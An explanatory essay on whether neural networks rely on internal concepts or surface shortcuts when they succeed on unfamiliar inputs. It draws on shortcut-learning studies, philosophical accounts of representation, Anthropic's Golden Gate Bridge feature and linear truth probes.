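# Whether neural networks use internal concepts when they succeed on unfamiliar inputs

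## Why does success on new inputs not show that a network uses concepts?

A neural network, a computer system that learns a task from examples, sometimes gives right answers on inputs unlike anything in its training data. It may have formed something like a concept, such as a general grasp of what a duck is, and applied it to the new case. Or the new input may share some superficial regularity with the old ones that is enough to produce the right answer. The two explanations often predict the same answers, so a run of right answers does not show which is correct.

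### Layers, activations and training

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Researchers call the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input its activations. When the input is a photograph, the network receives pixel values, and its last layer gives a score for each possible label. The weights stay the same from one photograph to the next but the activations change, so claims about what a network "represents" at a given moment are mostly claims about activations.

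Training sets a network's weights over thousands or billions of examples. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. For a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

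In its basic form, the training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in different ways. This causes most of the difficulty in determining whether a network uses concepts.

### Ways for an input to be new

Researchers usually split their data at random, train the network on one part and test it on the rest. The test examples are new to the network only in a weak sense, because they come from the same distribution as the training examples. An out-of-distribution input differs from the training data in some specifiable way, and the kind of difference matters.

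An input can be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a word appears only as the subject of sentences during training and then appears as an object. An input can also be new because something familiar appears in a different setting or format, as when a cow stands on a beach or a puzzle is reworded. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. These kinds of novelty overlap (a cow on a beach is also a new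 combination of familiar parts), so calling an input "out-of-distribution" is not very informative without specifying what has changed.

Statisticians make a related distinction between interpolation, handling inputs that resemble many training examples, and extrapolation, handling inputs with little or nothing like them in the training data. On a sceptical view that Millière and Buckner take seriously, language models do more than recite, but they mostly interpolate and become unreliable when they have to extrapolate. As Millière and Buckner acknowledge, the distinction needs a measure of similarity, and it is hard to choose one without taking sides. A picture of a duck in a bamboo forest is close to earlier pictures of ducks if similarity depends on the bird's shape, but far from them if it depends on the colour of most of the image.

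### Two networks that agree on the training data

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence, terms they owe to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is what a system observably does. Competence is the internal knowledge underlying a capacity, according to the definition that Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf report in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). Good performance is evidence of competence, but further facts can overturn that evidence. The test items may have been in the training data, or the network may rely on a shortcut, a surface pattern that accompanies the right answer but isn't what makes it right.

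Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that makes this measurable. They pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of scenery, and the network had to sort the birds into waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, and landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same images, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, while in the test set half of each kind appears over each. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Scenery therefore predicts the label well in training but no better than chance in the test.

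The team trained the same standard type of image classifier in two ways. Ordinary training minimised the average loss over all the images, while the alternative minimised the loss on whichever group was doing worst. Each group combined one kind of bird with one kind of scenery. Both networks labelled every training image correctly, including the rare ones. On test data with the same mix of groups as the training set, their average scores were 97.3% and 97.4%. But on the group that each handled worst, the network with ordinary training got 60.0% right and the other 76.9%, a difference that could not be seen in their training results or averages.

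The two bird networks support a logical point better than an empirical one. When the same two methods were used to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, they tied at 41.1% on the worst group, and Sagawa and colleagues regard both bird networks as poor. Still, the bird networks agreed perfectly on nearly five thousand training images and differed by 17 percentage points on new ones.

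Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed the exceptions from the training set, so that every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. After ordinary training, a network labelled 68.4% of the test images correctly, but only 33.4% in the group on which it did worst. Random guessing would have scored 50% on that group, so the network was relying on something misleading. But a network that used only the scenery would have mislabelled every mismatched image and scored 50% overall, so this one evidently learned something about the birds as well. When Roder and Schweighofer cut the birds out and pasted them onto shuffled backgrounds for training, overall accuracy rose to 95.1%. The same type of network could therefore learn to recognise the birds, but the original images offered an easier way to get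 the right label.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested three much larger models that had no training on the bird images, and all three scored lower on their worst group than overall. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% on its worst group. SAM 3, which marks out objects in pictures, scored 64.1% and 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a recent model that takes both pictures and text, scored 86.5% and 70.6%, even with an instruction to ignore the background. Some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with backgrounds, since none of the three had learned from examples how the dataset's makers separated waterbirds from landbirds. But a related error also occurs outside this dataset. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces some cases in which models report objects that are not in the picture to the backgrounds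 where those objects usually appear.

Even a hard out-of-distribution test may not show that a network uses concepts, because it rules out only the surface patterns that it disrupts, and experimenters can disrupt only the patterns they have thought of. A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues illustrates the problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. The network went by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners. If the experimenters had varied only the size of the shapes, a network that counted pixels would have failed, but this one would have kept answering correctly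 on out-of-distribution inputs and would have looked like a network that recognised shapes.

### What behaviour leaves open

Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks existed. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in 1907 that Hans did well only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. The horse was responding to slight, unintended movements that people made as the taps reached the right number. Hans could handle new sums and questioners other than his owner because the cue carried over to them. Geirhos and colleagues count the Clever Hans effect among the precedents for shortcuts in networks. They also tell a story, based on a colleague's recollection, about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

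Better experiments exposed the trick in the cases of Hans and the rats, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that, in principle, even the best experiment on behaviour could fail to show how a system works. Two systems could behave identically on every actual and possible input while processing those inputs differently. His best-known example is a machine that stores a giant table of all possible exchanges in a conversation, looks up what the other party has typed and sends back the stored reply. It would converse as sensibly as an intelligent person, but Block thinks it plainly has no intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to a defect in its linguistic behaviour, not to its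 inner workings.

Block's case only has to be logically possible, and we can infer little from it about any actual network. Nobody could build the table, because there are far too many possible conversations. As Millière and Buckner point out, language models do memorise some passages verbatim, but their capacity for memorising is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data. A finite network that handles a great many varied inputs has to compress somehow, so its behaviour limits what processes could be producing it. How much it limits them is an empirical question, and the bird classifiers suggest that we should not assume the limits are very tight.

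Failure on new inputs does not reliably show that a network lacks a concept, either. A system may have a competence and still fail for an unrelated reason, as a person who can do long division may fail to do it in a noisy room. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and it scores well if it needs few moves by human standards. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored low. The harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. After both settings were changed, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in attributing the low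 scores to the harness, but a rise of that size makes it unlikely that the lower score measured what the model could do.

A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Neither score shows what happens inside the model. ARC Prize based its description of the model's "symbolic world models" on replays and on notes the model wrote, and did not examine its activations.

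### The argument from training

Some sceptics commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They think testing is unnecessary because language models learn by predicting the next word, and so can only predict words, not reason or have concepts. Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this argument. Sceptics who make it overlook the later rounds of training, in which developers optimise the model for other things, such as being helpful in conversation. More importantly, they mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection, for comparison, favours whatever leads to more offspring, but eyes contribute to that by letting animals see.

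The bird classifiers are a simpler example of the same gap. Their task was only to give the right label, which did not determine whether a network would use the bird or the water. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) likewise argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we learn little about how a model meets its training objective from the objective itself.

Exposing the fallacy in an argument against concepts does not show that networks use them. Millière and Buckner accept that training data and objectives limit what a network can plausibly learn. Beckmann and Queloz, who argue that language models have a kind of understanding, also expect any one model to combine memorised passages, word statistics and rules of thumb based on shallow correlations with more general mechanisms. If they are right, the question of whether a model uses concepts or surface patterns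 has no single answer for the whole model, and researchers have to identify which mechanism it uses on a particular task.

### Three separate claims

Suppose a network whose training images included no waterbirds on land correctly labels a duck in a bamboo forest. Someone who says the network used the concept of a waterbird is making three claims, and each can be false even if the ones before it are true.

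The weakest claim is that the activations contain the information, meaning that some pattern in them varies with the kind of bird, whatever the scenery. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations.

Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Activations can carry a lot of information that does not affect the output. For example, the duck's kind might be readable from the activations while the answer depends on something else, such as a patch of blue in the picture. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers deliberately change the activations and see whether the answer changes as it should. Many philosophers call an internal state a representation only if it carries information and the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner add that a representation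 must be capable of being wrong.

The strongest claim is that the network is using a concept. Suppose the network has an internal detector for webbed feet, which carries information about the bird and causes the network to identify the duck in the forest correctly. The detector might still be useless for recognizing a duck whose feet are under water, and the network might be unable to combine it with what it has learned about nests or migration. On most accounts, a concept must apply across a range of situations and combine with other knowledge, though philosophers disagree about how much of this is necessary.

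## What must an internal state do to count as a concept in use?

Philosophers disagree about how much an internal state must do to count as a concept. The weaker conditions they have proposed are requirements for any representation, and a frog's visual system might well meet them. The stronger ones distinguish concepts from simpler representations.

### Carrying information

Almost every account begins with information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire and, to borrow another example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), mumps about measles. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this precise with mutual information, a measure of how much the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

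*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, which is high when many values are about equally likely and low when one value is nearly certain. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows *Y*. Yetman counts an internal state as carrying information about something whenever *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*) is above zero, although he expects it to be much larger in most real cases.

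Carrying information about a concept is a weak requirement, as the bird photographs show. Suppose half the pictures show waterbirds, so that the kind of bird has an entropy of one bit, and suppose the scenery matches the bird 95% of the time. A state that registers only whether the picture contains water carries about 0.71 bits of information about the kind of bird. In a test set where birds and scenery vary independently, the same state carries none. So the amount of information depends on the set of inputs, and a state can carry a lot of information about birds while responding only to water. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, but nobody thinks that a fire represents its smoke.

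### Using the information

Yetman adds three conditions. He considers the four together sufficient for representation but doesn't claim that each is necessary. The system must be able to exploit the information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour towards the thing the information is about, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt. And the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In his example, someone who navigates by a map of Toronto exploits the information it carries about the streets, unlike someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink to someone who is only trying to find the way. Without some such restriction, almost everything would represent almost everything else, because correlations are everywhere.

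Jacqueline Harding also requires use in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). According to Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), she would test for it by changing the activations and checking whether the system does its task less well. Williams divides use into causal sensitivity and success relevance. A system is causally sensitive to a state if its later processing responds to that state. Slight differences in colour between neurons would not meet this requirement, even if they happened to line up with something in the world, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Success relevance requires that the system succeed because its internal states correspond to the thing they supposedly represent. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by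 chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may be sensitive to those patterns, but their match with the asteroids does not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

Yetman rejects the link with success. If he held his map against the compass and took half the turns it showed, he would reliably get lost, but he would still have a map. The disagreement affects what an experimenter should look for. Damage to almost any active part of a network will probably make its answers worse, so a drop in performance is weak evidence of what the damaged part represented. A change in the answers that fits the supposed content is stronger evidence. An example would be if altering a state that supposedly stands for Tokyo's location made the model put Tokyo in the wrong country but didn't affect its arithmetic.

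### Being wrong

A representation can be false, which is hard to explain in terms of information alone. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so a state that only carried information could never be mistaken. Harding therefore requires that a representing state be able to misrepresent. According to Yetman, she wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. Yetman leaves out the requirement because he thinks neither explains anything without an account of what the system does with the representation.

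Anyone who keeps the requirement needs a standard for error beyond what the system happens to do. Many philosophers look for it in the state's history. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, explains that frogs kept the habit of snapping at small black flying things because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed, even though it did what frogs normally do. Beckmann and Queloz report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière extend this idea to networks. Training selects internal states for their effects, so it can give those states functions that they may fail to fulfil. A more permissive view requires only that other people can judge the system's applications of the concept as right or wrong.

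Suppose a state in a bird classifier becomes active for a landbird and causes the network to answer "waterbird". The state misrepresents the bird only if its function is to indicate waterbirds. If its function is to register water, and the landbird is standing on a beach, the state is accurate and the network's error is relying on water to classify the bird. To show misrepresentation, a researcher would therefore need to know why training kept the state, which is much harder to find out than what activates it.

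### Tracking one thing under many appearances

People can recognise a friend by her face, voice or handwriting, and combine what they learn from each encounter. Beckmann and Queloz use Ruth Millikan's term "same-tracking" for this ability to recognise the same thing through different appearances. They think it is central to what concepts do, because without it, people couldn't use what they learned about a thing from one appearance when they met it in another.

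A test for a concept has to vary widely how the thing appears and include similar things that fall outside the concept. A state that responds to every picture of a duck may be detecting ducks, birds or feathers, and telling these apart requires pictures of other things, such as geese and feather dusters. Same-tracking is also closely connected to success on out-of-distribution inputs. If a network maps a new description of a familiar thing to the same internal state as the old descriptions, whatever it has learned to do with that state carries over to the new description.

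### Recombination, absence and parts

The best-known condition on how concepts combine is the Generality Constraint, which Gareth Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It requires that a thinker be able to recombine the concepts they have. For example, someone who can think that the duck is wet, and who also has concepts of the stone and of being heavy, must be able to think that the duck is heavy and that the stone is wet. Evans exempted combinations in which the property is of the wrong sort for the thing. He argued that thinking that the duck is wet draws on two abilities, one for thinking about the duck and one for thinking of things as wet. If the second worked only with ducks, there would be little sense in calling it a separate ability. In neural networks, experiments on recombination test whether the same internal state makes the same contribution in many combinations,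 including some that were missing from the training data.

A creature might pass Evans's test and still be able to think only about what is in front of it. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Elisabeth Camp (2009) therefore also requires stimulus-independence, which means that a conceptual thinker can entertain many of these recombined thoughts when the situations they represent are absent. Without this ability, the creature couldn't use its representations to plan or to wonder what happened yesterday.

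This is awkward to apply to a language model, which always starts from an input. One reasonable version would be to set a task that involves a thing without mentioning or describing it, such as asking for a driving route from San Francisco to Sausalito, which calls for the Golden Gate Bridge. If a state that stands for the bridge became active and shaped the route, the model would have introduced the bridge without a cue that named it. But the model might only have learned that the names of the two places often appear near the name of the bridge, so a convincing test would use journeys that nobody is likely to have written about.

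Jerry Fodor went further and made claims about what thoughts consist of. In their review of his book *Concepts*, Stainton and Viger (2000) list several of his constraints, including that concepts are particular items in the mind and that they are constituents of thoughts. On this view, the thought that the duck is wet contains an item for the duck and an item for wetness, much as the sentence contains words. That would explain why people satisfy the Generality Constraint, because the same items can occur in other thoughts. Evans asked what a thinker is able to think and did not commit himself to inner symbols, so a system organised in some other way could meet his condition but not Fodor's. Evidence that a system meets Fodor's condition would be an internal part that recurs from thought to thought, together with some way for the system to keep track of the part's role. The role matters because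 the thought that the duck chased the goose has the same parts as the thought that the goose chased the duck.

### Shea's two kinds of computation

Two systems might have the same recombinable parts but process them quite differently. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) thinks this difference matters more than the structure of the representations. He calls a computational step faithful to content when true inputs lead to outputs that are true, or at least likely to be. A step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular things its inputs and outputs represent. Someone who sees certain shapes, textures and colours and thinks "that's a cat" takes a content-specific step. So does someone who goes directly from thinking that Fido is a dog to thinking that Fido barks. Each step usually gives the right result because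 of facts about cats or dogs, so it doesn't help someone draw conclusions about a parrot.

A step is non-content-specific if it is faithful whatever the representations are about. An example is the inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies". Someone who can make this inference can infer in the same way that a particular meerkat is skittish if all meerkats are, without having learned anything in particular about meerkats.

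Shea is concerned with the level above individual units, where whole patterns of activation represent things. At that level, an image classifier seems to work mostly in content-specific steps, even though each unit does the same arithmetic on whatever numbers it receives. He cites an analysis by Güçlü and van Gerven (2015) which suggests that successive layers turn edges into shapes and shapes into parts of objects, so that different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes. One would expect training to produce content-specific steps, because learning which images to label "train" helps a network very little in learning which to label "cherry".

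Content-specific steps are fast once learned, but learning them takes many examples, and new learning can overwrite old. Non-content-specific steps apply to anything the system can represent, but because they are so general, the system may have to search through a lot of stored material to find what is relevant. A content-specific step can succeed on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the old ones, such as another picture of a train. When the content itself is new, a system needs either fresh training or a procedure that does not depend on the content. Networks can apparently learn such procedures. Shea describes a network with a separate memory store, built by Chen and colleagues (2021), that learned to identify which item played a given role in a story even when the right answer went against the correlations in its training data.

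### Concepts as labels in working memory

In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation, and that much of their usefulness comes from connecting the two. He describes a concept as a temporary label in working memory, the small store where people hold and manipulate a few things at a time. A label combines freely with other labels to form thoughts. It also gives access to a much larger body of information about its subject, a lot of it stored in special-purpose systems for seeing, moving, feeling or navigating.

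Suppose someone wonders whether a chair will fit in the car. The labels for the chair and the car combine into a thought, and each label calls up what the person's visual and motor systems have stored about that object. The person then imagines manoeuvring the chair through the door, relying on assumptions about shapes and movements that they probably couldn't put into words. This simulation may also reveal something unexpected, such as that the chair would leave no room for the children. The person can remember the conclusion that the chair will fit as a new thought, and reason from it without running the simulation again.

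Such simulations can lead to conclusions that reasoning misses. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, cites experiments in which people predicted when water would spill from a tilted glass. Those who reasoned about it were usually wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass could get it right.

Knowledge can also pass from special-purpose systems into general reasoning. People learn to recognise birds largely by sight, in content-specific steps. A person who reflects on which things she calls birds may notice that they all have bills, and can then believe this explicitly. If she later learns that the Gentoo penguin is a bird, she can infer that it has a bill. This kind of inference works just as well for any other subject.

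Evidence from brain damage supports separating labels from stored information. People with semantic dementia lose the information itself, so when shown a cup, they cannot name it or say what to do with it. People with semantic aphasia keep much of it and may do well on simple tasks or with a cue, but they have trouble selecting and using what they know when a task gets complicated.

The weakest part of the account may be the link between a label and its information. Edouard Machery's review of *Concepts at the Interface* (2026) points out that thinking about cats can make him think about poetry. If a label is connected to whatever it can bring to mind, his concept of a cat is connected to poetry, and eventually to everything he knows. Shea could exclude poetry because it isn't about cats, but he would then need to explain what makes a stored movement or feeling about cats, and Machery doubts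 that he can. Shea deliberately leaves aside what gives a concept its content, so the answer has to come from elsewhere.

Shea also uses the word "concept" narrowly. Like the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, he reserves it for the freely recombinable elements of deliberate thought, though he acknowledges that many people who study animals apply it to any sophisticated ability to categorise. A network that sorted birds perfectly but did nothing like deliberating would lack concepts in Shea's sense and might have them in the wider one. That difference is a matter of definition, but it is an empirical question whether one internal state both draws on specific knowledge about birds and takes part in inferences that work for any subject.

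### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The standard example in this debate is an internal state of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model that takes both text and pictures, and it was made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-describe the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very long list. Each feature, including the one for the bridge, is in effect a direction in the space of possible activations.

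The Golden Gate Bridge feature clearly carries information about the bridge. It activates when the bridge's name appears in English and, according to Anthropic, when the bridge is discussed in Japanese, Chinese or Greek. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". This variety is also evidence that the feature tracks the same thing across different inputs. A feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks would have responded to the same inputs, so Templeton and colleagues checked for false alarms. They found the strongest activations only when the bridge was present in the text or picture.

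The evidence is less clear for weaker activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the input has nothing to do with the bridge. If so, the name describes only the feature's strongest activations. The weak activations may be noise that doesn't affect later layers. But if they do affect later layers, the model also uses the feature for something else, and the name is misleading.

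Beckmann and Queloz raise a different doubt, which is that even a very specific correlation does not show that a state represents anything. Any model that predicts text efficiently will have internal states that correlate with whatever the text is about. To test whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature had effects, Templeton and colleagues forced it to ten times its normal maximum. The model then turned conversations on any topic to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of saying that it was an AI without one. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature has causal effects and that the system actively uses it.

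The experiment shows that changing the feature can change the model's output, but it is weak evidence about how the model normally uses the feature, because the model never produces a value that high by itself. Extreme values may also disturb other features. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, a model fits more features into a layer than the layer has units by letting their directions overlap slightly. If two directions are 88 degrees apart, a push along one moves the activations along the other by about 3.5% as much. This hardly matters at the feature's normal maximum, but at ten times that maximum, the movement along the other direction is about 35% of the normal maximum, and many other features may get a similar push at the same time.

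Even an increase that affected only this feature would leave two explanations open. The feature might represent the bridge, or it might only make the model more likely to produce words about the bridge. In either case, a large enough increase would make the model keep mentioning the bridge. Small changes within the feature's normal range would be more informative, as would switching the feature off and asking the model what colour the bridge is or which city it is in. If those answers got worse and answers about the Brooklyn Bridge did not, there would be good reason to think the model ordinarily relies on the feature for what it knows about this bridge.

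Beckmann and Queloz also connect the model's false claim about its body with the condition that a concept can be misapplied. But the researchers caused that error by forcing the feature to activate. Pushing a fuel gauge to "full" by hand produces a false reading only because the gauge already has the function of showing how much fuel there is, and forcing the feature does not show that it has a comparable function. If training did give it the function of indicating the bridge, a more telling case would be a spontaneous error, in which a picture of another red suspension bridge strongly activated the feature and the model went on to describe the wrong bridge.

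These experiments do not systematically test the stronger conditions, which are that the feature makes the same contribution in new combinations and that it guides an answer when nothing in the input mentions or shows the bridge. It is especially unclear whether the model's representations have constituent structure. A model can represent the Matterhorn as tall, symmetrical and pyramidal by having several features active together, and Beckmann and Queloz see this as a way of combining features systematically. But adding features together does not record which goes with which. A red tyre on a car and a tyre on a red car would activate the same features for redness, cars and tyres, so the model would need another way to distinguish them.

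Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms features that unite the different appearances of one thing or property. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it learns factual connections between features, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball, and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding, the highest tier, when it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates them. They place the bridge feature in the lowest tier and say it provides a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

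Their conclusion is more modest than the word "conceptual" may suggest. Their lowest tier requires roughly same-tracking and a causal role, and they say the comparison with human concepts holds on some theories of concepts. A model could reach this tier without meeting the criteria set by Evans, Camp, Fodor or Shea. Other features strengthen their case for same-tracking. A feature for transport infrastructure responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and Tarng and colleagues (2025) found a feature for eyes that responds to the colon in a typed smiley face.

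### Can a system that works only with text represent things in the world?

Claude 3 Sonnet can receive pictures of the bridge. Many language models have processed only text, and some philosophers think this alone prevents their internal states from representing bridges, whatever the experiments show. Patrick Butlin argued in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that a plain language model performs only linguistic tasks and therefore cannot represent the objects that language describes. He was more hopeful about chatbots, because their tasks may concern the world beyond the text.

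Williams takes up a related thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of the speakers. Its replies about coconuts may seem sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and apparently no way of connecting the signal to them.

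The thought experiment is most persuasive if a state can represent something only through causal contact or correlation with it. Williams explores another way a state could represent something, structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a modest correspondence of this kind in models trained on text. The similarities among the activation patterns for colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" partly matched the similarities among the colours themselves.

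Williams does not think such a match is enough. Structural correspondences are easy to find, and this one might exist only because people use the words for similar colours in similar ways. The model would then be exploiting a correspondence with the statistics of English, and the match with the colours would be a side effect. He applies his two conditions on use to rule this out.

There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that language models answered questions about capital cities partly by adding a particular list of numbers to the activations. When they added the same list in other contexts, it tended to change the model's output from a country to its capital, such as from China to Beijing or from Somalia to Mogadishu, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. So later processing in these models seems to respond to certain relations between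 activations.

Success relevance is more difficult because it depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. "Warsaw" is then wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the next word people would write. He identifies the task by looking at which outcomes shaped the model. Basic training rewards probable words, whether or not they are true. When people then rate the model's answers for honesty and helpfulness, the meaning of those answers helps determine which dispositions survive, so the model can acquire the task of answering truthfully.

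A model with only the basic training might still represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting words. Williams suggests an experiment to test this. Texts may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the pattern of word associations differs from the pattern of capitals. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit one pattern or the other more closely and see which change improved its performance.

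Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of this test with locations. When they pushed a model's activations for a city away from the values that matched its true latitude and longitude, the model got worse at saying which country the city was in. But they did not test the rival correspondence, between activations and word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, which by Williams's argument is the wrong standard for models that have learned only to predict words.

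Williams claims only that text-based models could represent things in the world, and his reply to the octopus thought experiment seems to support that claim. His appeal to human ratings is weaker, because raters reward the answers they believe. In his own example, most raters would keep rewarding "Warsaw". Unless raters check the facts, their ratings may tie a model's task to common opinion about the world as much as to the world itself.

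### Conditions and tests

| Condition on the internal state | Observation that would meet it | Published tests of the Golden Gate Bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about a thing | Its activity reduces uncertainty about the thing across a stated set of inputs | Met |
| The system uses that information | Changes within the normal range alter the answers in ways that fit the thing | Partly met: the feature has effects, but at ten times its normal maximum |
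| It can misrepresent | It has the function of indicating the thing, becomes active without it, and causes a mistake | Open: the only error came from forcing the feature |
| It tracks one thing under many appearances | It responds to varied presentations of the thing and not to similar things | Met for strong activations, in dispute for weak ones |
| It satisfies the Generality Constraint | It makes the same contribution in many combinations, including new ones | Untested |
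| It is stimulus-independent | It guides an answer when nothing in the input mentions or shows the thing | Untested |
| It is a constituent of thoughts | It recurs in different thoughts, and the system keeps track of its role in each | Untested |
| It links both kinds of computation | It draws on specific knowledge of the thing and also enters inferences that work for any subject | Untested |

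## What can be learned by reading a network's activations?

Researchers read activations in two main ways. They can train a probe to detect one property chosen in advance. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, the tool that produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to break activations into features. They then work out what each feature responds to. Both tools learn from a sample of inputs, so either can fail on new inputs that the network handles well.

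### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They collect statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", label each as true or false, and run them through the model. For each statement, they record one layer's activations at the last token. Chatbot models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can reflect the whole statement. The researchers give the probe only these activations, not the text.

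A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The *h*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is the constant. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. With activations of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, weights of 2, 1 and −0.5, and a constant of 0.1, the total is 0.6 and the probe gives a probability of about 0.65 that the statement is true. A real probe has many more weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

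Training adjusts the probe's weights so that *p* moves towards 1 for true statements and towards 0 for false ones, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then test the probe on statements left out of training. The probe's trained weights define a direction in activation space. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) call this the layer's truth direction in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one.

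A probe's high score might reflect what the probe learned more than anything in the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked this by giving Llama 3.1 8B random weights and training probes on its activations for statements about animals. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

### Control tasks and selectivity

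*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a more demanding check. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They compared this with a control task in which each distinct word is assigned a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags follow no rule, a probe can do well only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

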